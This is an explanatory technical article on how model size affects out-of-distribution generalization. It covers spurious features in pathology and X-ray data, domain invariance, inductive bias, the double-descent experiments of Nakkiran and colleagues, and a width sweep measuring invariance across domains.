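# Model size and out-of-distribution generalization: training fit, cross-domain invariance and double descent

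## What it means for a larger model to generalize under shift

Out-of-distribution generalization is a machine-learning model's ability to predict correctly on data from a different source than its training data. Developers usually train a model on whatever data they can collect and then use it more widely, so the two sources often differ. Neural networks have grown very large, and larger networks fit their training data more closely. But experiments have given conflicting results on whether they also do better on data from other sources.

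*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying generalization under shift, includes 455,954 small image patches from microscope scans of lymph nodes at five hospitals. A classifier learns to detect tumour in patches from three of the hospitals and is then tested on patches from the other two. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021), a standard image network trained this way misclassified 16.4% of the patches from one unseen hospital and 28.7% of those from the other. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing would misclassify 50%. A network ten times as large can fit the three training hospitals at least as well, but that alone does not show how well it will do on the unseen ones.

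### Domains, shifts and features

Each hospital here is a *domain*, a source of data with its own joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs x and labels y. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training and test distributions. Since p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), either factor can change. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y | x), the relation between input and label, stays the same. A new staining procedure comes close to this, because the dye doesn't change the correct diagnosis for the cells. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that points to staining as the main difference between hospitals in data of this kind.

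The relation between input and label can also change, as with chest X-rays from different hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on scans from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of scans from one system and 1.2% from the other, and a network could identify the system a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861 (the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it). The trained network reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two systems and 0.815 at a third. To test whether the difference in prevalence caused this gap, the researchers resampled the training data. When both systems had equal rates of pneumonia, the network did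 about as well at the third system as at the original two. A tenfold difference in rates improved its performance at the original two but not at the third.

Signs of disease in the lung are a *core feature*, one that predicts the label in every domain. The visual marks of a particular hospital are a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label only in some. Ordinary training has no means of telling them apart. As Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, describe it, *empirical risk minimization* (ERM) pools the examples from all training domains, ignores which domain each came from, and looks for the model f that minimizes the average loss

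(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n is the number of examples and ℓ is a penalty for wrong predictions. If hospital marks lower that average, ERM will tend to use them.

Some shifts involve no new domain. In what Koh and colleagues call subpopulation shift, the test data come from the same domains as the training data but in different proportions, and the usual measure is the error on the domain where the model does worst. A model can have a low average error and still fail badly on a group that made up one per cent of its training set.

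### Invariance is not accuracy

One popular remedy is to keep the model from distinguishing between domains. A typical image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of numbers z (the representation), and a final layer, which turns z into a prediction. Galstyan and colleagues call representations *domain-invariant* if p(z) is the same in every domain, so that z can't be used to tell which hospital a patch came from. The stricter, class-conditional form requires p(z | y), the distribution of z given the label y, to be the same in every domain, so tumour patches have one distribution of z at all hospitals and healthy patches have another. Researchers sometimes impose the same condition on the model's predictions instead.

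Neither form measures accuracy on a new domain. A network that maps every image to the same z satisfies both and is useless. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a less trivial example on the number line. Inputs in the training domain lie evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. Inputs in the new domain lie evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is right in both domains. If the representation adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the new ones, both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so p(z) is identical. But label 1 occupies the upper half of the interval in the training domain and the lower half in the new one. Any final layer is therefore wrong about each z in exactly one domain, and its two error rates add up to 1, so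 lowering the error on the training domain raises it on the new one by the same amount.

Class-conditional invariance fails in this example. Galstyan and colleagues prove that if it holds across the training and test domains together, and the classes are equally common in every domain, then zero error on the training domains implies zero error on the test domains. This is a strict condition, and developers cannot check it for a hospital whose data they have never seen.

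A model can also be accurate without being invariant. The same researchers took a network already trained on general photographs, froze its feature extractor and trained only the final layer on the lymph-node patches. The hospitals remained easy to tell apart in its features, yet error at the harder of the two unseen hospitals fell from 28.7% to 7.7%. The architecture and earlier training also differed, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the lack of invariance, but the lack of invariance clearly did not prevent it.

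Recent pathology models are less invariant to medical centre than one might hope. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten models, including Phikon-v2. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's features recovered the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. How much this matters seems to depend on the training data. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, trained slide classifiers on the features of six such models, raising the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in steps from none to complete. On test data without the correlation, accuracy fell as the training correlation rose, substantially in most configurations. They then tried ComBat, a statistical correction that removes each hospital's characteristic offset and scale from the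 features. The overall score fell in 34 of 48 configurations, which suggests that removing hospital information can also remove diagnostic information.

### Ways of making a model larger

"Model size" can refer to several quantities. The width of a network is the number of units (or, in image networks, channels) in each layer, and its depth is the number of layers. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied width from 1 to 96 on one dataset and the number of random features, m, from 1 to 10,000 on another. A random-features model uses a fixed random matrix W to convert the input x into m numbers, ReLU(Wx), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts only the m weights of a linear classifier applied to these numbers.

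Theoretical work often varies the input dimension instead. A plain linear model has one weight per input, so its parameter count must equal its input dimension, as *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) points out. The only way to enlarge it is to record more about each example.

Widening a network, adding inputs and adding random features are different ways to make a model larger. Adding inputs changes the data, which widening does not, and its effect under shift will depend on whether the new inputs are core features, spurious features or noise. A random-features model can only reweight randomly generated features, whereas a wider or deeper network learns its own. Even a single parameter count can combine two quantities. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) re-examines a well-known experiment in which the count rose first because the regression had more weights to fit,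 and later because a fixed number of fitted weights drew on a richer set of features. When each quantity was varied separately, test error fell and then rose as the number of fitted weights increased, but fell and levelled off as the feature set grew richer.

A model *interpolates* when it fits its training data with zero, or nearly zero, error. The *interpolation threshold* is the model size, or the training time, at which this first becomes possible. Test error sometimes peaks near this threshold and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. An *overparameterized* model is larger than it needs to be to interpolate. Some researchers instead apply the term to any model that fits perfectly, and others to any model with more parameters than training examples. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Over-parameterization*, objects that the first usage would make a straight line overparameterized whenever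 it separates two clusters of points, and that under the second, duplicating examples would change whether a model qualifies. He calls a model overparameterized if it could lose some parameters and still reach near-zero training loss, which amounts to the definition given here.

### What the training data leave open

A larger model family could generalize better or worse under shift, as an example with two data points shows. Suppose y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1. The only straight line through both points is y = x, which predicts 3 at x = 3. In the larger family of quadratics, every curve of the form y = x + c·x(x − 1) passes through them and predicts 3 + 6c at x = 3, which can be any number. Both y = x and y = x² fit the two points exactly, so the data can't be used to tell which is the true relation. If it is y = x², the line is wrong at x = 3 and the larger family contains the right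 answer (c = 1). If it is y = x, the larger family contains that too (c = 0), along with infinitely many curves that fit the points but predict the wrong value at x = 3.

Yousefzadeh states a general version for polynomials. If the degree is high enough, infinitely many functions agree closely throughout the region that the training points enclose but differ outside it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Their examples suggest that this is a problem in practice. They built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using different representatives of the same clusters of nearly interchangeable variants. All the models did about equally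 well on British patients, but their errors varied widely on patients of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

They also analysed random-features regression past the interpolation threshold. Two models with independently drawn matrices W have practically the same error on the training distribution. Yet for either model, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error while barely changing the other's.

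*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) observes that when many models fit the training data perfectly, the loss no longer determines which one is selected. That depends instead on the training procedure's *inductive bias*, its systematic tendency to arrive at some solutions and not others.

### Minimum norm and maximum margin

Two such tendencies are understood well enough to calculate with. The first, in regression, is toward the *minimum-norm* solution, the interpolating model whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. D'Amour and colleagues note that gradient descent, the standard training method, selects this solution in random-features regression when the weights start at zero. Among the quadratics above, the minimum-norm solution is y = x/2 + x²/2. It predicts 6 at x = 3, halfway between the predictions of the line and the parabola, so it is wrong if either of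 them is the true function.

In classification, the counterpart is the *maximum-margin* solution, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Equivalently, it has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in the direction of its correct label. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on a linear model with the usual losses approaches this solution given unlimited time. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) credits Lyu and Li with extending the result to a class of deep networks.

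A toy case with two features shows what this does under shift. The label y is +1 for tumour and −1 for healthy tissue. The core feature x₁ always equals y. The spurious feature x₂, such as the stain's tint, is either +B or −B. The classifier predicts the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Suppose first that in the training hospitals the tint always has the same sign as the label. The margin condition is then w₁ + Bw₂ ≥ 1, and the weights with the smallest norm that meet it are w₁ = 1/(1 + B²) and w₂ = B/(1 + B²). At a hospital where the tint has the opposite sign to the label, the score in the direction of the correct label is (1 − B²)/(1 + B²). This is negative for any B above 1, so every prediction there is wrong. The weights w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 fit the training data equally well and give correct predictions at both kinds of hospital, but their norm is larger.

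Adding one tumour patch with the "wrong" tint introduces a second condition, w₁ − Bw₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so one exception is enough to remove the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues start from the puzzle that real classifiers rely on spurious features even though real training sets usually contain exceptions.

Their explanation is that core features in real data are harder to use than x₁. On image data they found that the weights needed to separate the classes by core features alone grow with the number of examples. A classifier can then keep its weights smaller by using the spurious feature for the majority and core features only for the few exceptions. If r is the norm needed for the exceptions divided by the norm needed for the whole training set, and the spurious feature is ±1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier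 is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. With r = 0.04 the weight is at least 0.6. With r = 1, when the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole training set, it cannot be above zero. They also found that gradient descent approaches the maximum margin very slowly, and that a stronger spurious correlation slows it further, so training for a realistic time can leave weight on the tint even in the toy case with exceptions.

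Enlarging a model changes which rules fit the training data, and therefore which of them has the smallest norm or the widest margin. The argument so far does not establish whether this new rule will rely more or less on core features than the old one.

### Reading a result about size and shift

Results about model size and generalization under shift can depend on what the researchers varied. A finding about width may not hold for input dimension, and one obtained with ERM may not hold under a training objective that gives extra weight to rare groups or penalizes domain information. In published model families, the larger models have often been trained on more data, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of size.

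Shifts such as a new stain, a reversed correlation or a change in the proportions of patients place different demands on a model, and success on one is weak evidence of success on another. Koh and colleagues cite work in which models that withstood artificial image corruptions still failed on shifts between datasets.

Finally, whether a larger model generalizes better can depend on what a study measures. As a model grows, its error on the new domain, its error on the worst group, the invariance of its representations, and the gap between its in-distribution and out-of-distribution error can move in different directions. For example, if a larger network cuts error from 10% to 4% at the training hospitals and from 20% to 16% at a new one, the gap widens from 10 to 12 percentage points even though the larger network makes fewer errors at the new hospital.

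## The double-descent experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues

Practitioners found that neural networks with enough parameters to fit random labels often did better on new data than smaller ones. This differed from the long-standing account in statistics textbooks, in which test error falls and then rises as a model grows, forming a U. In that account, a model with few parameters misses real patterns in the data, and one with many parameters also fits accidental patterns.

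In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) proposed one curve that covers both observations and named it double descent. The curve follows the U up to the interpolation threshold, then falls again, typically below the bottom of the U. Their clearest example is a regression on random waves, which works like the random-features model described earlier but with waves in place of ReLU. They fitted it to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. With 10,000 waves, the fewest that could fit every image exactly, the model could not classify new digits. Adding more waves reduced the error to below that of the best smaller model.

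They found a similar curve for networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits. The threshold came at about 40,000 parameters, which is the number of training examples multiplied by the ten classes. A network of this kind reaches that size with about 50 hidden units.

Belkin and colleagues attribute the second fall in test error to smaller weight norms. Past the threshold, many functions fit the data exactly, and a larger model can represent more of them, including smoother ones with smaller weights. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, a model with 40 random features fitted the points with a weight norm of about 695, after scaling for the number of features. With 4,000 features, the norm was about 159 and the curve looked much smoother.

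They also reported double descent in decision trees, but that evidence is weaker. They plotted error against parameter count, which they increased first by adding leaves to a single tree and then, once the tree could grow no further, by averaging more trees. *A U-turn on Double Descent* varies the two separately. With the number of trees fixed, error fell and then levelled off or rose as leaves were added. With the number of leaves fixed, error only fell as trees were added. Switching from leaves to trees at a different point moved the peak or removed it. This objection applies to trees, boosting and linear regression, but it has less force against experiments that only widen a neural network.

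### Networks, data and training

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, ran experiments of that kind on three families of deep networks. The first is a family of ResNet18s, image networks with 18 layers. The researchers gave the four successive blocks of layers k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels and varied k. The standard ResNet18 has k = 64, the largest width in their main figure, so the peak in that figure occurs in networks narrower than the standard one. Later researchers reused this family to study invariance across domains.

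The second family has five layers, four of them convolutional with the same pattern of widths. At k = 64 such a network has about 1.56 million parameters and can classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The third family is Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, trained to translate. The researchers varied the length of the vector that represents each word or word fragment, and scaled the width of the other layers with it. Within each family, the networks differ only in width, so the study does not compare shallow and deep networks.

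The image data came from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. The translation data were about 160,000 German–English sentence pairs from TED talks and 200,000 English–French pairs from another standard dataset.

For the main figure, the researchers trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with 15% *label noise*, meaning each training image had a 15% chance of receiving a random wrong label. They drew the wrong labels once and kept them for the whole run, so a large enough network could memorize them. Training lasted 4,000 epochs (passes through the data), or about 1.56 million updates in batches of 128 images. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, without weight decay or dropout, two standard methods for discouraging a network from fitting its data too closely. Long training without these methods lets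 a network fit its wrong labels, which affects how far the results apply elsewhere.

### Error as the network widens

As k increased, test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The peak came where the networks could only just fit their training labels. The table shows where Nakkiran and colleagues did and did not find a peak.

| Data and network | Added label noise | Peak as width grows | Peak as training continues |
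|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 (Adam) or 5-layer network (SGD) | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, the same networks | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 or 5-layer network | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| Translation, Transformer | none | yes | no |

On CIFAR-10 without added noise, the ResNet18s' error levelled off around the threshold, and as the researchers added noise, the plateau grew into a peak. In a blog post about the study, Nakkiran and colleagues write that without added noise the peak is "much smaller and easy to miss". The optimizer can also affect whether a peak appears. On clean CIFAR-10 images without augmentation, the 5-layer networks had a peak when trained with Adam but not with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler method.

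Wider networks did worse only over a limited range of widths, leading up to the peak in test error near the interpolation threshold. Past the peak, more width helped again, so a network at the peak would have improved if it had been either narrower or wider.

These errors were also measured on test data from the same source as the training data. Neither the rising nor the falling part of the curve measures how a wider network would perform at a new hospital, where a spurious feature that lowered these errors may no longer predict the label.

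### Training time and sample size

Double descent also appeared when the researchers kept the network fixed and trained it for longer. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet18's test error fell, rose as its training error approached zero, and then fell again. For a medium-sized network that could barely fit the data by the end of training, test error fell and then rose, so it was best to stop training early. In networks too small to fit the data, test error kept falling.

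Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern with three optimizers and three learning-rate schedules. In some runs with 10% noise, the error at the end of training was lower than at the first minimum. Stopping those runs when the error began to rise would have produced a worse network.

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, repeated the ResNet18 experiment with noise levels from 0 to 10%, averaging ten runs at each setting. The second fall in test error appeared only in the wider networks and only above about 2.5% noise. At the higher noise levels it was smaller than the rise before it, so stopping early was again the better choice. They explain the pattern by differences in how quickly a network learns different features. If label noise mainly affects what the network learns quickly, error rises while the network fits the noise, then falls when informative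 features that it learns more slowly begin to contribute. To support this explanation, they eliminated the second fall in two ways. Taking slow features out of the images also made the network less accurate, but changing the training dynamics did not.

The third effect is that more training data can increase error. More data lowers the whole curve of error against size, but it also moves the peak to the right, because fitting more examples takes a larger model. At some sizes, the shift outweighs the drop. Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers on 4,000 and on 18,000 examples of German–English translation. At certain intermediate sizes, the models trained on 4.5 times as much data had higher perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each next word of the correct translation. On CIFAR-10, they found a range of widths at which four times as many images brought no improvement.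 They never saw more data do harm when they stopped training at the best moment.

### Effective model complexity

Width, training time and sample size all affect whether a network can fit its training data. Nakkiran and colleagues use one quantity to describe all three effects. The *effective model complexity* (EMC) of a training procedure T, for data from a distribution D and a tolerance ε, is

EMC(T) = max { n : the average training error of T on n samples from D is at most ε }.

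Suppose a ResNet18 of some width, trained for 4,000 epochs, can get its average training error below the tolerance on at most 30,000 images. This training procedure has an EMC of 30,000. It is underparameterized for a training set of 50,000 images and overparameterized for one of 10,000. Widening the network or training it for longer raises the EMC, while stronger weight decay lowers it. Adding label noise also lowers it, because noisy labels are harder to fit.

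Older measures of complexity, such as the VC dimension, depend on what a type of model could fit in principle. They leave out training time and label noise, both of which moved the peak in test error in these experiments.

The *generalized double descent hypothesis* then distinguishes three regimes:

- If the EMC is sufficiently smaller than the number of training samples n, any change that raises it lowers test error.
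- If the EMC is sufficiently larger than n, any change that raises it also lowers test error.
- If the EMC is close to n, a change that raises it may lower test error or increase it.

The researchers call this hypothesis informal because they have no principled way to choose ε (they use 0.1) and do not define "sufficiently" smaller or larger. They also don't fully understand how the width of the critical interval between the first two regimes depends on the data and the training procedure.

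The choice of ε matters when labels are noisy. When 15% of the labels are wrong, a network that assigned every training image its true class would still have a training error of 15%. To meet the 10% criterion, it would have to memorize at least a third of the wrong labels. With 5% of the labels wrong, the same network would meet the criterion without memorizing any. The measured threshold can therefore fall before or after the point where a network starts fitting noise.

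Nakkiran and colleagues do not specify the width of the critical interval, which makes their hypothesis hard to refute. If test error rises with size somewhere, one can always say that the interval extends that far. Stephenson and Lee see some tension between the hypothesis and their own results, because they could raise the EMC by training for longer without producing a peak. The hypothesis allows for this, since error may rise or fall near the threshold. Their stronger objection is that in some linear models, test error reaches its minimum at a finite ratio of features to examples and rises as more features are added. This conflicts with the second regime unless the critical interval is very wide.

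### Why error peaks at the threshold

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation that they call an intuition. At the threshold, effectively only one solution fits the training data. Making it fit even a few wrong labels distorts it everywhere, including on images far from the mislabelled ones. A much larger network has many solutions that fit the training data, and some of them still classify most new images correctly despite fitting the wrong labels. SGD tends to find one of these, though the researchers say they do not yet understand why.

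Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate this in the blog post with polynomials fitted to noisy samples from a cubic curve. A polynomial whose degree is just high enough to pass through every sample swings wildly between them. One of degree 1,000 also passes through every sample but stays close to the cubic. A reader pointed out that this result depends on how the polynomials are scaled, because the scaling in the post favors low-degree terms. With equal scaling, the high-degree polynomial overfitted too. Nakkiran and colleagues agreed that scaling matters but noted that the rescaled polynomial was still fairly smooth apart from narrow spikes, so its error was much lower than that of a degree-20 polynomial. The size of the second fall in test error thus depends on how well the training procedure's inductive bias suits the data.

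If a single distorted solution causes the peak, averaging several networks should reduce it, because each is distorted differently. The researchers trained five ResNet18s at each width, drew the label noise separately for each, and combined their predictions on each test image by vote. Voting helped most near the threshold. This result fits that explanation, though part of the benefit may come from the different wrong labels cancelling out.

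Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, ran a more direct test with the 5-layer networks on CIFAR-10. At each width, they compared ordinary networks with an approximate Bayesian ensemble. They built the ensemble by adding random noise to the training updates, so that the weights moved through many settings compatible with the data, and averaging the predictions. With 20% label noise, the ordinary networks' test loss peaked near the threshold, but the ensemble's had no pronounced peak.

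They then replaced every label with a random one. The best possible prediction was then a probability of 1/10 for each class, which gives a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.303. At k = 14, the ensemble's loss was 2.303 and the ordinary networks' average loss was 8.659. A model would get a loss of 8.659 if it gave the observed label a probability of about 1 in 5,800 every time. The ordinary networks had fitted the random labels and made confident predictions even though every class was equally likely.

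The ensemble method also penalized large weights, so averaging was not its only difference from the ordinary networks. Averaging ordinary networks was less effective. With 20% noise, Cheng and Spiegel had to average at least 32 of them before error stopped rising between k = 8 and k = 10. With fully random labels, loss still rose between k = 10 and k = 14 when they averaged 16. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the peak comes from relying on one fitted network, not from width alone.

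### Noise, augmentation and adversarial training

Label noise raises the peak in test error and moves it toward larger networks, since wrong labels take more capacity to fit. In the experiments, data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of the training images) also moved the peak toward larger networks. A network has to fit many versions of each image, so it reaches the interpolation threshold at a larger width.

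Nakkiran and colleagues use label noise as a stand-in for any mismatch between the data and what the networks can represent. They do not think the effect is fundamentally about random labels. Suppose some labels were changed by a fixed formula too complicated for any network in the family to learn. A perfect classifier could undo the changes, but to the networks they would be indistinguishable from noise, and the peak should look the same. The peaks on clean CIFAR-100 and clean translation data partly support this view, although real datasets also contain accidental labelling errors.

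Adversarial training produced a prominent peak without any added noise. In this method, researchers search for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's loss, then train the network on the altered image. Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s this way on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured *robust error*, the error on test images altered in the same way. Because the networks had trained against the same kind of alteration, the result provides little evidence about how networks perform under distribution shifts they have not met in training.

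### Noisy labels and clean labels

The paper contains one mild distribution shift, since the researchers trained the networks on labels with added noise but measured error against clean test labels in most of the figures. The images have the same distribution in training and testing, but the relation between image and label differs. In the main figure, they used noisy test labels instead. They remark that the two error curves are linear rescalings of each other.

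Let e be a network's error on clean labels and p the probability of a wrong label, with ten classes. If the network predicts the true class, which happens with probability 1 − e, it disagrees with the noisy label whenever that label is wrong, so with probability p. If it predicts a false class, it agrees with the noisy label only when the noise happens to land on that class. This has probability p/9, because the noise is spread evenly over nine wrong classes. Adding the two cases gives

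noisy error = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p/9) = p + (1 − 10p/9)e.

With p = 0.15, the error on noisy labels is 0.15 + 0.833e, where e is the error on clean labels. A network with 10% error on clean labels has 23.3% on noisy ones, and a network with 20% has 31.7%. The conversion shrinks differences between networks by a sixth but preserves their ranking, so any peak appears at the same width in both curves.

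This depends on the noise being unrelated to the image. Suppose the annotators had labelled most photographs of wolves taken in daylight as dogs. A network that learned this habit would do well on test labels from the same annotators and badly on correct ones, and a network that ignored it would do the reverse, so their ranking could change with the labels used. Shifts between hospitals are more like this case, because marks of the hospital are correlated with the diagnosis. Larger networks keep their advantage when random noise is removed from the labels, but this is no evidence that they keep it when a spurious correlation disappears.

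### The dispute over practical relevance

Researchers disagree about how much the peak matters for networks in use. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it usually disappears with optimal *early stopping*, which ends training when test error is lowest. This is consistent with their hypothesis, since a network stopped early may never get close to zero training error. The peak remained in at least one case, ResNet18s trained on clean CIFAR-100. OpenAI, where one of the researchers worked, summarized the finding as applying to networks trained without early stopping or regularization. This summary is slightly too narrow, because the paper also reports double descent in 5-layer networks regularized with a weight decay of 0.0005.

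Weight decay penalizes the squared size of the weights. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, asked whether the right amount of it removes the peak. They proved that it does for linear regression in which the inputs vary equally in all directions and a model of size d uses d random combinations of them. With the best penalty for each d, the expected test error never rises as d grows. They then trained the 5-layer networks on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of weight decay. Test error had the usual peak with little or no weight decay, but fell almost steadily as width grew when they used the best amount for each width.

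No single penalty strength worked for every width, so a developer who settles on one value and then enlarges the network could still run into a peak in test error. Tuning the penalty also does not guarantee that more data helps. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues constructed a regression with two inputs, one of which is present in only 2% of examples, where the label is +20 or −20 at random. Even with the best penalty for each sample size, the expected error is higher with two training examples (above 8.179) than with one (below 8.157).

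Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, use double descent as an example of a phenomenon that attracts more research than its practical importance justifies. Developers nearly always regularize their networks, through explicit penalties, early stopping or the randomness of SGD, and the peak in test error is then not expected to appear. They observe that the peak is generally absent from studies of how error changes with size in language models and vision transformers. They see little value in explaining it for its own sake, but think it is useful as an extreme case for testing broader theories. They also credit it with prompting new work on memorization and underspecification.

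Those studies may show no peak because many large models never get near the interpolation threshold, which is a simpler explanation than regularization. Belkin and colleagues made this point about ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand classes. By their rule of one parameter per example and class, fitting it exactly could take around a billion parameters, more than many image networks had at the time. Language models that see most of their training text only once are even further from fitting it perfectly. If so, scaling studies mostly cover the first descent, and their smooth curves are weak evidence about what would happen at the threshold.

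That could change as developers run short of new text and train on the same text repeatedly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models many times over on the same 200 million tokens (words or word fragments). With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on held-out text than one with 600 million, even though the researchers had tuned the number of repetitions for each. When they also tuned the weight decay, the best value for the two larger models was 3.2, about thirty times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily with model size across the four sizes they trained.

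Their result partly supports both sides. A larger model did worse under standard settings, so the problem isn't confined to small image networks with artificial noise. But they did not observe a second descent, and tuning alone removed the rise. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise reports that strong weight decay reduces the harm from overfitting to repeated data by about 70%, and notes that its formula for predicting loss does not cover double descent.

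### Whether double descent is new or mysterious

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson traces double descent back at least to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, three decades before it became a prominent topic in deep learning. He also reproduces it in a linear model, which shows that it doesn't require a neural network.

His explanation uses *effective dimensionality*, which counts how many directions in the space of weights the data actually determine. If λᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves in direction i, and α is a positive constant, the count is

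Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α).

With α = 1 and three directions whose curvatures are 99, 1 and 0, the sum is 0.99 + 0.5 + 0, or about 1.5. The data determine the first direction almost completely, the second partly and the third not at all. Wilson measured this sum in ResNet18s of increasing width trained on CIFAR-100. It rose until the networks could fit the data and then fell, along with the test loss. He argues that as a network grows, flat solutions, whose parameters can change without raising the loss much, make up a larger share of the solutions that fit, so training is more likely to reach one, and that flat solutions tend to be simpler.

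The historical claim is well supported, as is the explanation of the peak for linear models. The explanation for deep networks is less complete. Wilson acknowledges that flatness depends on how the network is parameterized, so it cannot be the full explanation, and he says it is an open question why larger networks favour simpler solutions. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) similarly reports that theorists have characterized the peak rigorously in linear regression, random-features models and kernel methods, but that a complete theory for nonlinear deep networks "remains elusive".

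Even a complete theory of this kind would not establish how a model performs under distribution shift, because the simplest solution may rely on a spurious feature, as the maximum-margin classifier did with the stain's tint. Tuning weight decay would not necessarily correct this, because developers normally choose its value using held-out data from the training hospitals.

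## A width sweep on coloured digits: better fit, less invariance

Nakkiran and colleagues varied the width of their networks but tested them on data from the same source as the training data. In 2021 Galstyan and colleagues trained the same family of ResNet18s on several domains and tested them on an unseen one. Wider networks fitted the training domains better, but their representations were less invariant between those domains and the unseen one. The claim that larger networks gain fit and lose invariance comes directly from this result.

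Galstyan and colleagues give the experiment two sentences in the main text of a study with a different focus. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had recently shown that none of the many methods proposed for generalizing across domains did significantly better than ERM on realistic data. Galstyan and colleagues wanted to know why, so they built tools for dividing a network's error into parts.

### Four parts of an error

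Their method uses four error rates, all computed with the trained feature extractor held fixed:

- e₀′ is the network's error on the training domains.
- e₁′ is the lowest error any final layer could reach on the unseen domains if someone fitted it to them.
- e₂′ is the error on the unseen domains of the one final layer that does best on all domains together.
- e₃′ is the network's actual error on the unseen domains.

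Each rate is usually at least as high as the one before, so the first rate and the three increases after it divide the final error into four parts. For example, a tumour classifier might have rates of 2%, 5%, 9% and 20%.

| Part of the error | Size | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Underfitting (e₀′) | 2 points | The network makes mistakes even at the training hospitals |
| Inseparability (e₁′ − e₀′) | 3 points | The features mix tumour and healthy patches from the new hospital |
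| Misalignment (e₂′ − e₁′) | 4 points | Each hospital has a good boundary, but no single boundary suits them all |
| Classifier non-invariance (e₃′ − e₂′) | 11 points | A better shared boundary exists, but training did not find it |

A different final layer on the same features would remove more than half of this error, but a developer would need labelled patches from the new hospital to find it. A part of the error can also be negative, for instance when the unseen domain is easier than the training ones. Galstyan and colleagues never observed this, and they prove under some assumptions that it does not happen on average over random splits of the domains.

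### Measuring invariance with a domain classifier

To measure invariance, they fit a linear classifier that predicts the domain from the representation z, and subtract the accuracy of guessing:

distinguishability = accuracy − 1/n,

where n is the number of domains. A value of zero means that no linear classifier can tell the domains apart. They chose a linear classifier because the network's final layer is also linear, so the measure ignores any domain information that the final layer could not use.

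They compute this value for the training domains alone (d₀′), for training and unseen domains together (d₁′), and for the same mixture within each class (d₂′). To keep n equal, they drop one training domain when they add an unseen one. With three domains, guessing is right a third of the time, so domain classifier accuracies of 43%, 73% and 78% would give values of about 0.10, 0.40 and 0.45. Such a network would represent its training hospitals almost alike but the new one differently.

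Two propositions connect invariance to error. The first states that if p(z) is the same in every domain, including the unseen ones, and one final layer classifies all of them perfectly, then p(z | y) is also the same in every domain. It does not apply to the number-line example of Zhao and colleagues, because no final layer classifies both of that example's domains correctly. The second proposition, given earlier, states that class-conditional invariance across all domains and zero training error together imply zero error on the unseen domains.

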